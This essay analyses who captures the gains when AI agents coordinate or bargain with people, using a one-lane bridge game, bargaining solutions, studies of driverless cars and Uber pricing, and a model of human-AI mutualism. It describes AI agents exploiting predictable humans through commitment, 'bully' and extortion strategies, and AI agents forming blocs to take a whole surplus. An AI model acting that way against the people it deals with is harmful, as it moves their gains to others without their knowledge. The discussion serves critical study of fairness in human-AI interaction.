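# Who captures the gains when AI agents coordinate better than humans do

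## What a joint score leaves out

Human-AI coordination is the study of how people and AI systems act together when each one's outcome depends on what the other does. The AI may be a program that plays a cooking game with a person, a language model that haggles over a price, or a driverless car among human drivers. Much of the research belongs to a wider field, cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines as AI research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare.

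Researchers usually report success as a joint score, which is the sum or average of what all parties get, or one reward for the whole team. In *Overcooked*, a video game that has become a standard test, two players cook and deliver onion soup, and the score depends on the soups served. The results in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), for example, include the total mean reward for each kitchen layout, one number for the agent and its partner together. A bargaining study might add up what both sides gained from a deal, and a traffic study might average everyone's travel time.

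A joint score is useful because a learning algorithm needs something to maximise, a single number makes rival methods easy to compare, and a team must produce something before there are gains to divide. But it cannot show whether the person in the team is better off. The natural comparison for that is the pre-AI baseline, which is what a person got in the same situation before AI agents took part. A different comparison is with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree or coordinate. Whatever a party gets above that point is its surplus. A joint score also leaves out burden, which is the effort, waiting, risk and adaptation that a party contributes.

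### Shared rewards and mixed interests

How much a joint score omits depends on the game. In a shared-reward game, every player receives the same reward. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of strategic tests for AI models, writes this as R₁(s,a) = … = Rₙ(s,a) for every state s and every combination of actions a, and lists *Overcooked* and the card game *Hanabi* as examples. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) gives a simpler example in which two drivers meet head-on on a narrow road and each picks a side. Each driver gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. No outcome favours one driver over the other, so the joint score omits nothing about the payoffs.

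In games of pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so there is no joint gain to divide. Dafoe and colleagues describe mixed-motive games, which fall between pure conflict and pure common interest because the players' interests partly align and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller may both want a deal, but each wants a better price. In these games, a joint score can rise while one player's payoff falls.

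Most of economic life is mixed-motive, but AI research has been slow to study it that way. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues observed that the field's best-known successes were in games of pure conflict (go, poker, StarCraft) and that newer work was moving towards games of pure common interest. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) still describes mixed-motive benchmarks as less systematically covered than either extreme, although supply chains, platforms, joint ventures and licensing deals are all mixed-motive. This gap matters here because the question of who gets the gain doesn't arise at either extreme. Pure conflict produces no joint gain, and in a shared-reward game the rules have already fixed how the reward is divided.

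### Two cars at a one-lane bridge

A small mixed-motive game illustrates the problem. Two cars arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each driver either goes or waits. The payoffs are invented, with car A's written first, and one unit is worth the same to both drivers.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 4, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that both drivers are human. They usually take turns, but in one of every five encounters both wait. Over 100 encounters they cross smoothly 80 times, and each smooth crossing is worth 5 in total, so the joint score is 400. Each driver goes first 40 times and second 40 times, so each scores 200.

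Now an AI car replaces one of the drivers. It always goes first, and the human always yields, since yielding earns 1 point and a collision loses 10. There are no more standoffs. The joint score over 100 encounters is 500, of which the AI car gets 400 and the human 100.

| Over 100 encounters | Two humans | Human and AI car |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 400 | 500 |
| The human's total | 200 | 100 |
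| The other car's total | 200 | 400 |
| Times the human waits | 60 | 100 |
| Times the other car waits | 60 | 0 |

The joint score is up 25% but the human's total has halved, so a researcher who reported only the joint score would make the result look like a success.

Whether the human driver gains or loses also depends on the baseline. If the disagreement point is a standoff, with 0 for each side, the driver's surplus is 100, because coordinating with the AI car still beats sitting at the bridge. Compared with the pre-AI baseline of 200, the same driver has lost 100. Both figures are correct, and a company defending its cars would presumably cite the surplus. The driver's pie share (one party's surplus divided by the surplus of all parties together) has dropped from 50% to 20%. Bargaining theory addresses what share would be fair.

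Traffic can become smoother without the human losing points. The extra 100 points come entirely from ending the 20 standoffs. Who goes first only moves points from one car to the other, without changing the total. If the cars took strict turns going first, each would get 250. A human who goes first in h of the 100 encounters gets 100 + 3h, which exceeds the human's old score of 200 once h reaches 34. The AI car could go first in the other 66 encounters, nearly twice as often as the human, and still leave the human slightly better off than before.

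### Split, burden and predictability

The bridge contains three separate effects that a joint score can hide. The plainest is the unequal split, 400 against 100. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they simulated 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany. They converted 40% of the vehicles to driverless cars that learned to minimise their own travel times. Average travel time across all vehicles improved by 0.50% compared with the period before the switch. The driverless cars improved by 3.74%, while the remaining human drivers got slower by 1.66%. These effects are small, and the simulated humans stopped learning new routes once the driverless cars arrived, so real drivers might do better. But the direction of the effects is what the bridge would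 suggest, and the average doesn't show it.

A shifted burden is harder to see than an unequal split, because it can occur even when the payoffs are equal. In the bridge game, total waits fall from 120 to 100 when the AI car arrives, but the human's own waits rise from 60 to 100. If the payoffs include the annoyance of waiting, the unequal split already reflects this burden, but payoffs often leave such burdens out. In *Overcooked*, a soup earns the same reward whether the two players share the carrying or one of them does all of it.

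Shared-reward games also have this problem, because players who receive the same reward can still divide the work unevenly. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that people may compensate for an idle agent, so a high team reward can hide how little the agent contributed. They paired people with four kinds of trained agent and counted the useful hand-offs between the players, such as one putting an onion on the counter and the other cooking it. The correlation between reward and hand-offs was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone, but only 0.19 in one where a single player could do everything. The score is therefore a poor guide to how the team worked when cooperation is optional, though the result does not establish that the humans worked harder, because hand-offs do not measure effort.

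Researchers can measure the burden on the human partners. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts the human members' actions separately from the whole team's, although its humans are simulated. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) pairs the team score with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) adds a question on whether the work was balanced. These measures are much better than nothing, but most are self-reports, and a person with no other partner to compare with may not know what a fair load feels like.

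The remaining effect is exploitation, which here means gaining at another party's expense by predicting how that party will respond and acting on it. Always going first works best against someone who reliably gives way. Against a driver who went anyway in 20 encounters out of 100, the AI car would score 80 × 4 − 20 × 10 = 120 instead of 400. Most of its advantage therefore depends on the human being predictable.

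An unequal split is not by itself evidence of exploitation. Suppose a road sign gave priority to traffic from the AI car's end of the bridge. The totals in that direction would again be 400 and 100, but the car would be following a rule that applies to both sides, and the human would have the same priority on the way home. To tell the two cases apart, we need information that no score contains, such as whether the car also goes first against drivers who tend not to yield. The car is exploiting timid drivers if it pushes ahead only of them.

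### Who receives the AI's share

So far "the AI car" has received the 400 points, but that is shorthand for whoever benefits from them. When Dafoe and colleagues discuss gains on the road, they attribute them to drivers "or the principals in whose interests they are driving". A principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, and for an AI agent, several parties could fill that role.

The user may capture the gains. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 employees, with no human intervention during the bargaining. The money and goods went to the employees. In the main run, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, a respectable joint result. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where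 the median price was $12. This moved gains from one person to another without the losers noticing, and participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically.

The gains may go to the company that owns or runs the system. Uber's pricing algorithm sets both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, passengers paid more, Uber's cut grew, most drivers earned less per hour, and drivers spent more time waiting unpaid for jobs. This case involves both an unequal split and a shifted burden. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, report that Uber's share rose from roughly 25% to 29% of fares, and that Uber did not recognise the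 figures. The drivers volunteered their data and the study simply compares trips before and after the change, so other changes in the trade may explain part of the difference.

The developer may also capture some of the gains, and its share can be hard to distinguish from the user's. Suppose someone sends a shopping agent to find a coffee machine and gets back a short list. As Candelon, Andres and Manchon note, that person cannot tell whether the ranking reflects quality or what a seller paid for placement. If sellers did pay, some of the value of the user's purchase has gone to whoever built the agent.

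The AI's share may also go to other members of the public. When the driverless cars in Ingolstadt save time, their passengers do too. Passengers on one side of the bridge have as good a claim to a quick crossing as the driver on the other. That makes them the most sympathetic recipients of the AI's share, but the gains are still split between them and the human drivers.

Most laboratory experiments on cooperation with machines don't tell participants what happens to the machine's earnings. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 such experiments and found that 132 left this out. Two studies passed the money to the programmer, and seven paid it to an uninvolved person. The others told participants that the machine kept its earnings or that nobody received them.

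Not telling people who collects a machine's earnings changes their behaviour. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, about 30% of participants shared money with a human partner. About 24% shared with a machine when its programmer or another participant would collect the money, compared with 13% when the machine itself "earned" it and 9% when nobody did. Among people told nothing about who would collect, 14% shared, close to the rates among those who knew that no human would benefit. Outside the laboratory a company usually does benefit, so most of these experiments probably understate how considerate people would be if they knew who was collecting.

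The human's total falls from 200 to 100 whether or not anyone enjoys the other 400. One might object that a machine without interests cannot be better off, so it cannot take anything from anyone. The premise may well be right for a car or a pricing algorithm, but the human still loses 100. If the machine acts for a person, that person gets the gain. If it benefits nobody (perhaps it is an empty car returning to the depot, and no customer or owner gains from its arriving sooner), the 400 should not be in the sum at all, and what people get from the bridge has dropped from 400 to 100. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust the joint score even more.

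A US federal appeals court took a similar view of who is acting in August 2026, when it considered whether Perplexity's shopping agent had illegally accessed Amazon's website. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court held that under the federal computer-fraud statute, the user accesses the site, not the AI tool. The holding covers only that statute and leaves open who profits.

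The objection has force where the same person is on both sides. If a robot helps its owner cook a dinner that the owner then eats, there is no second party to capture the gains, and the only remaining concern is the owner's burden. A weaker version of this applies to the bridge. Someone who sometimes rides in the AI car and sometimes drives an ordinary one gets 4 points per encounter in the AI car and 1 in the ordinary car. By the same arithmetic as before, this person beats the old baseline if more than a third of their encounters are in the AI car. Someone who never rides in one stays at 100.

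## How bargaining theory divides a gain

Each smooth crossing of the bridge is worth 5 points, and the AI car took 4 of them by always going first. By varying who goes first, the two cars can reach any split of the 5 points that gives each side between 1 and 4. Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with which of these splits two parties will, or should, settle on.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out the standard model of bargaining, which describes a negotiation by the payoffs from each possible agreement and the disagreement point, meaning the payoffs if the parties fail to agree. A bargaining rule picks one agreement from any such problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as an arbitrator's advice. Nash intended his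 as a prediction. When one side is a much stronger bargainer, the predicted split can differ greatly from the one an arbitrator would advise, since accurately predicting a split doesn't show that it is fair.

### Four rules for one bridge

**The Nash solution** is the agreement that maximises the product of the two surpluses. Write a and h for what the AI car and the human get, and d_A and d_H for what each gets without a deal. The quantity to maximise is

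(a − d_A) × (h − d_H).

If a failed negotiation leaves both cars with 0, this is a × h, which is largest on the line at 2.5 each, so the cars take strict turns.

Nash derived the product rule from four axioms, which no other rule satisfies together. No other deal can make one party better off without hurting the other (Pareto optimality). Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs (symmetry). Changing the units of a party's payoff doesn't change the deal (scale invariance). If some of the other deals become impossible, the parties still choose the same one (contraction independence).

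The solution doesn't always give both sides equal gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen, a knife and other small goods, and the solution is a trade that raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. Their utilities are measured on separate scales, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. If the two can also pay each other, and money is a good enough measure of what they want, the solution gives them equal money profits.

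Critics mostly reject the axiom of contraction independence. Suppose a traffic rule caps the AI car at 2.5 points per encounter. The cap removes every deal that favours the AI car and none that favours the human, yet the Nash solution stays at 2.5 each. The economist William Thomson, quoted in *Independence and Implementation* (2011), thinks one can make a convincing case that the axiom ignores too much for this reason. Nash argued in its defence that bargainers rarely know exactly which deals are possible, and that they compare a proposed compromise only with deals fairly close to it.

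Symmetry is at least as doubtful an assumption when one party is a machine, because Nash used it to express equal bargaining skill. He also assumed that both parties are highly rational and know each other's preferences. Dropping symmetry gives the weighted Nash solution, which raises each party's surplus to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. If both parties get 0 without a deal, and the weights are p for the AI and 1 − p for the human, the AI car gets 5p, up to its maximum of 4. With 70% of the bargaining power, the AI would get 3.5.

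**The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution** responds to the criticism of contraction independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms and proved that they too single out one solution. It starts from the most each party could get in any deal that the other would still accept. Call these best cases m_A and m_H. The solution is the best deal at which both sides achieve the same fraction of their possible gain:

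(a − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (h − d_H) / (m_H − d_H).

On the uncapped bridge, each side's best case is 4, so the split is again 2.5 each. With the cap, the AI's best case falls to 2.5, and the split moves to about 1.9 for the AI and 3.1 for the human.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. As Kıbrıs states it, if new deals become possible without changing the other side's best case, one side must not end up worse off. Anyone persuaded by Nash's defence of his fourth axiom has to reject this one, because no solution can satisfy both along with the first three. They would object that a best case neither side expects to reach shouldn't change the deal they make.

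**The egalitarian solution** gives both sides the largest equal surplus possible, so a − d_A = h − d_H. Ehud Kalai characterised it in 1977. It satisfies symmetry, a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, and strong monotonicity, which means that nobody loses when more deals become possible. Neither of the other two solutions guarantees this. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the human loses about 0.6 points when the cap on the AI car is lifted, even though every old deal is still available. People usually bring in AI agents to make more deals possible, so a rule under which nobody loses from that is appealing.

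The egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. It requires that a point to one party be comparable with a point to the other, which critics don't accept. If the AI car's payoffs were recorded in units half the size, every number would double, and equal gains would give the car 1.67 of the original points and the human 3.33. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky deals would not change. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this to a disagreement at the core of bargaining theory. On one view payoffs only represent preferences, and on the other they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. For a human and a machine, the concrete view works when both sides' payoffs are money or minutes that some person gains or loses. It is hard to see how an AI agent's training reward could be compared with a driver's annoyance.

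**The Shapley value**, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, applies to any number of parties, provided they can share the proceeds freely, as with money. Imagine the parties joining the project one at a time, in random order. Each receives what its arrival adds on average. If v(S) is what a group S can secure by itself and n is the number of parties, then party i gets

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

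where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. On the bridge, whichever car arrives second adds all 5 points, so each gets 2.5.

The axioms are that the parties share out the whole value, that interchangeable parties get the same share, that a party which adds nothing gets nothing, and that a party's share in two games added together is the sum of its shares in each. Critics usually object to the last axiom, additivity. It makes the formula tractable, but a party's position may be quite different when two negotiations are linked, because it can trade a concession in one for an advantage in the other.

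### A better alternative moves the split

All four rules agree when the cars have the same alternatives. If the AI car has another route worth 2, and the human still gets 0 without a deal, the disagreement point becomes (2, 0). On a real bridge, the human could cross once the other car had left, so a closer everyday match is a buyer who can go to another seller.

The Nash solution maximises (a − 2) × h, which gives the AI 3.5 and the human 1.5. Equal gains give the same split, because each side then has a surplus of 1.5. The Shapley value also gives the AI 3.5, the average of the 2 it adds if it arrives first and the 5 it adds if it arrives second. For Kalai-Smorodinsky, the AI's best case is still 4, but the human's drops to 3, because the AI would refuse anything below 2. Solving (a − 2)/2 = h/3 with a + h = 5 gives the AI 3.2 and the human 1.8.

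| Payoffs per encounter (AI, human) | Neither has another route | AI has a route worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.2, 1.8 |
| Egalitarian | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Joint score | 5 | 5 |

The AI car never takes the other route, but having it available moves up to a full point per encounter from the human to the AI, while their joint score stays at 5. Two human drivers averaged 2 points each at this bridge before the AI arrived, so the human now does worse than before under every rule in the table. Under the Nash and equal-gains rules, the human does worse once the AI's alternative is worth more than 1.

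The pie share doesn't reflect the change either. Under Nash or equal gains, the human gets 50% with or without the other route, although the total surplus has shrunk from 5 to 3. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) report pie shares in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests for language models, and call each side's alternative its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement).

A party can also improve its position by making failure worse for the other side. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. On the bridge line, the Nash solution gives the AI (5 + d_A − d_H)/2, as long as that falls between 1 and 4, so only the gap between the two disagreement payoffs matters. If the AI car could take 1 point from the human in a standoff, it would get 3, the same as if it had an alternative worth 1. Unlike the threat, which creates nothing, the alternative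 would also be of some use if the talks failed.

### Why patience pays

The four rules don't specify how the parties negotiate. In 1953, Nash proposed describing actual bargaining procedures and checking whether they lead to the same deals as the rules. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) surveys the work that followed. The best-known procedure is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 alternating-offers game. One side proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay hurts both sides because each values a later payoff less than an earlier one.

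Suppose a payoff keeps 95% of its value to the AI for each round of delay, but only 90% to the human. Economists call these figures discount factors. Write f_A and f_H for them. Each side, when proposing, offers just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting, and working this through gives the AI, if it proposes first, a share of

(1 − f_H) / (1 − f_A × f_H) = 0.10 / 0.145, or about 69%.

The AI gets 3.45 of the 5 points and the human gets 1.55. The human could refuse and propose a split that secures 1.72 in the next round, but the delay makes that worth only 1.55 now, so refusing gains nothing. The AI would still get 3.28 if the human made the first offer. If both discount factors were 95%, whoever proposed first would get 2.56 and the other would get 2.44. As both sides become equally and almost perfectly patient, the split approaches the Nash solution. Kıbrıs credits this result to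 Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986).

The other side accepts the first offer, so nobody waits. An observer would see a quick deal and a full joint score, but not the pressure that produced the split. This pressure is probably common when one side is software, because another hour of haggling is little burden to a company's agent but takes up the evening of the person at the other end.

Caution also reduces a party's share. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants to be high. If both sides are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution is a tariff of 0.5. If the candidate dislikes risk (its payoff is the square root of the tariff), the Nash tariff falls to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38. Each side therefore does best to act as though it were indifferent to risk, whatever the other does.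 A developer can build an agent to act this way, while a cautious person has to pretend.

The alternating-offers model also qualifies the example of the second route. If the AI car has to end the talks to take a route worth 2, its threat to leave is not credible, because two very patient sides would split the points evenly, giving it 2.5. The route then affects the split only if it is worth more than 2.5. A route worth 2 moves the split to 3.5 and 1.5 only if the AI keeps collecting the 2 while there is no agreement. AI agents may well be in that position more often than people are, since one system can keep serving other customers during a negotiation, whereas a person selling a car usually has only one to sell.

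### When AI agents bargain as one bloc

When three or more parties bargain, some can join forces. Suppose one human and two AI agents must divide a sum of money, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. Each has a Shapley value of one third of the money, because if they arrive in random order, each is equally likely to arrive second and complete the majority. If one company binds the two agents to vote together, they win every time and take everything. *The Bargaining Advantages of Combining with Others* (1982) describes this result with three human bargainers. Each member of the bloc goes from an expected third to a half, and since the sum of money is unchanged, that gain comes entirely from the third the outsider would have expected.

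If all three have to agree, merging has the opposite effect. When they bargain separately, each party gets a third of the money, so the two AI agents get two thirds between them. If the agents merge and bargain as one, they get half and the human gets the other half. The agents lose a sixth of the money to the human because merging leaves them with one veto instead of two. The economist John Harsanyi described this result, known as the joint-bargaining paradox, in 1977.

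The paradox depends on the merged parties acting as one. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* cites an earlier result that the paradox disappears for players indifferent to risk if members of a bloc can share their winnings and still act individually. Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for members who can each still make proposals. The bloc's weight then reflects its size, which in this example restores its two-thirds share.

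Players can even gain by forming a bloc when the division needs unanimous agreement. In Imai's example, two players who dislike risk bargain with one who doesn't mind it. If the cautious players bargain separately, they get a quarter of the money each, or half in total. If a single representative bargains for both, they get only a third in total. But if they first sign a contract that makes one of them bargain as though indifferent to risk, the pair can take two thirds. Agents with one owner could presumably adopt such a contract more easily than two strangers.

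Blocs don't always gain under majority rule either. The 1982 article considers five parties with 49, 17, 17, 9 and 8 votes. If the two smallest merge, their combined power falls. (By the Shapley formula it goes from a tenth each to a sixth together. The article prints 0.15 each as the starting figure, which the formula doesn't support, but the merger loses power either way.)

When a company's agents deal with many people, each person bargains with the company separately, so neither committee models the situation perfectly. Chae and Heidhues come closer in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*. They study two players on the same side of two independent markets, such as cable operators negotiating with broadcasters in different areas, and show that the players can increase their bargaining power by combining. Ray and Vohra (2025) say there is still no widely applicable account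 of how a group divides a surplus when smaller groups within it can block agreements.

In the three-party examples, AI agents that form a bloc leave the human with nothing if they don't need the human's consent. If they do need it, the human keeps at least a third of the gain unless the bloc finds a way to bargain harder.

### Does being needed keep people ahead?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the same issue between humanity and the whole population of AI systems. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks when people will be better off than they were before AI, and points out that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement payoff, which for people may be lower than the pre-AI baseline, as it was for the driver at the bridge.

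In the model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability, κ | What the AI achieves, by its own goal, per unit of resources |
| Independence, θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without human support |
| Threshold, x̄ | The human share needed to keep up the labour and institutions the AI relies on |
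| Human productivity, s | How much AI improves what people get from resources (1 before AI) |
| Alignment, α | The weight the AI gives to human payoffs rather than its own goal |
| Bargaining power, p | The AI's advantages in patience, commitment and speed |
| Costs of conflict | What each side loses if bargaining fails; γ is the AI's loss as a fraction of its full output |

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, x and s are both 1, so the payoff is about 0.63. Once AI raises s, people can get the same payoff with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If s is 3, they need a third of the resources.

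Mohseni's first result concerns an AI that cares only about its own goal, so that α = 0. Some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if, and only if,

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

Alone, the AI produces a fraction θ of what it could produce with human support. If it gives humans a share x in return for that support, it keeps 1 − x. This benefits the AI only while 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will give up at most 1 − θ. With s = 3 and a threshold of 0.05, people need a third of the resources. An AI that is half independent (θ = 0.5) would give up as much as half, so a deal is possible. An AI that is 80% independent (θ = 0.8) would give up at most a fifth, which is less than people need. The AI's capability doesn't affect the condition because it multiplies what the AI gets with humans and without them equally.

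People have a second source of leverage if they can impose losses on the AI in a conflict. Even when the AI needs nothing from them (θ = 1), it will accept a division that leaves them above their baseline if γ is greater than x_h. But γ measures these losses relative to the AI's output, so it shrinks towards zero if the AI becomes more productive while people's capacity to impose losses stays fixed.

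Even when a mutually beneficial deal is possible, the parties may strike a different one. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters and found that the condition for a mutually beneficial exchange held in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power explains the difference. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the parameters, so they aren't probabilities.

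In a smaller set of runs, exchange alone was enough to keep people above their baseline in 36% of cases under the Nash solution, 39% under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 59% under the egalitarian solution. Mohseni attributes the egalitarian figure to the arbitrary units in which the model measures payoffs. The choice of bargaining rule made little difference when the AI hardly needed people. Where the AI's independence was above 0.8, the median alignment needed to keep people above their baseline was over 0.96 out of 1 under all three rules.

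Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that people will lose their leverage as AI becomes more capable. The assumptions are that a more capable AI needs people less, loses relatively less from conflict with them, can hurt them more and bargains better. The claim that nearly perfect alignment will eventually be necessary also requires the AI to have insatiable goals, meaning that its use for an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with people's. Most of the results treat humanity and AI as one bargainer each.

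Mohseni cites several versions of the opposing view, that people will stay needed and so keep their bargaining power. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that when AI complements people rather than replacing them, they "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their power in labour markets and politics. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argues that there may be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it will go to the tasks where its advantage is greatest. He allows an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because starving people to make more AI might then be profitable. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects people's interest in other people to remain an advantage.

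Mohseni replies that Smith's argument shows only that θ is below 1. For people to beat their baseline, the value they add has to exceed the share they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners doesn't remove this limit, because it can raise the human share only as far as 1 − θ. The arithmetic seems right to me, but it leaves open the main dispute, which is whether independence will get high enough for the first result to matter. It may never do so if new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect.

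Mohseni concedes more to other objections. One is that growth could make people very cheap to support. Mohseni agrees, and accepts that if human productivity rises as fast as AI capability, the alignment required stays well short of perfect in the version of the model used for the calculations. Another is that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, in which case they keep their baseline. Mohseni accepts this too, but notes that an AI could hurt people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Laws and institutions protect the weaker side while someone can enforce them, so the outcome depends on who the enforcer is and what it cares about. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the model is whoever controls it.

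That last case is the closest to the present, and there the more pressing result may be about competition among people. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on the input. Workers or suppliers can avoid this by bargaining jointly. In a computed example, an elite of 5% controls what the AI depends on and stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their baseline when the AI is only half independent. This gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the two groups are equal in both, the gap at half independence disappears. Where the assumption holds, people can be above the pre-AI baseline on average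 while most are below it.

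## How prediction and commitment win the larger share

The AI car at the bridge gets the larger share because the human expects it to go and responds sensibly, not because the two agree on a split of the kind bargaining theory describes. To get the larger share deliberately, an AI agent needs a human model, which is a learned or assumed description of how people act, and a way to commit to a course of action while the human is still adapting.

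### From predicting to leading

Suppose the human driver expects the AI car to go with probability p. Yielding earns 1 point if the AI car goes and nothing if it waits, so it earns p on average. Going earns 4 if the AI car waits and loses 10 if it goes, which averages

4 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 4 − 14p.

Yielding is better for the human once p exceeds 4/15, or about 27%. A collision is so much worse than a wait that the human doesn't need to be sure the AI car will go.

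The AI car could run the same calculation about the human. If it predicted the human's next move and then chose its best response (the action with the best expected result for itself), it would go when facing drivers who usually yield and wait for drivers who go more than 27% of the time. Prediction alone therefore doesn't win the larger share, because the car would be a follower and any sufficiently stubborn human could make it wait.

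In game theory, a Stackelberg leader fixes its behaviour first and lets the other party adapt. It therefore needs to predict how the human will respond to each possible policy. If the AI car always waits, the human learns to go, and the AI gets 1. If it always goes, the human learns to yield, and the AI gets 4, so it chooses to always go. Yielding is also the human's best response, but the human does all the adapting, and the payoffs don't include that burden.

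Becoming the leader can mean losing points at first. Suppose the human remembers ten earlier encounters in which the other car always waited, and estimates p as the fraction of all encounters so far in which the other car went. The estimate passes 4/15 after the AI car has gone four times. Until then the human goes too, so there are four collisions and each side loses 40 points. After that the AI car gets 4 points per encounter instead of the 1 it would get by waiting, and it recovers its losses within another 15 encounters. After 100 encounters it has 344 points and the human has 56. Real drivers would need far less persuading, since the speed of an approaching car or a company's reputation can convince them without a collision.

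In 2001 the computer scientists Michael Littman and Peter Stone named a strategy of this kind "bully". It commits to the action that brings it the highest reward once the other player has adapted. It is well suited to exploiting simple learning programs that track only the rewards from their own actions. A program that learns to yield to a car that always goes is making no mistake, because yielding is its best response. Engineers apply similar reasoning to driverless cars that plan around human reactions and to fleets that predict drivers' route choices. A leader could instead commit to strict turn-taking and penalise anyone who jumps the queue.

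### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a repeated game, an agent can lead less crudely than by always going. It can make cooperation worthwhile for the other side while keeping most of the gain. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed how to do this in the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting in any single round, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

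Take mutual defection, worth 1 each, as the disagreement point. An extortion strategy ties the two players' surpluses together over a long game:

s_X − 1 = χ × (s_Y − 1).

Here s_X is the extortioner's average score, s_Y is the other player's, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the extortioner's surplus is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does, so the extortioner's share of the pie is 75%. The other player can earn more only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score three times as fast.

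The strategy looks only at the previous round. For a factor of 3, Press and Dyson give the probabilities in the second column below.

| Who cooperated last round | Chance the extortioner cooperates next | Change from last round | Extortioner's surplus − 3 × the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the other player | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
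| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next round minus its move last round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row it equals the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. The fourth column must therefore also average zero, which gives the equation. This holds however the other player chooses. Press and Dyson's own proof sets a determinant to zero, so researchers call these "zero-determinant" strategies.

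Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It scores 3.73 per round and the other player scores 1.91. Their joint score is still 5.64, or 94% of the 6 points that full cooperation would produce.

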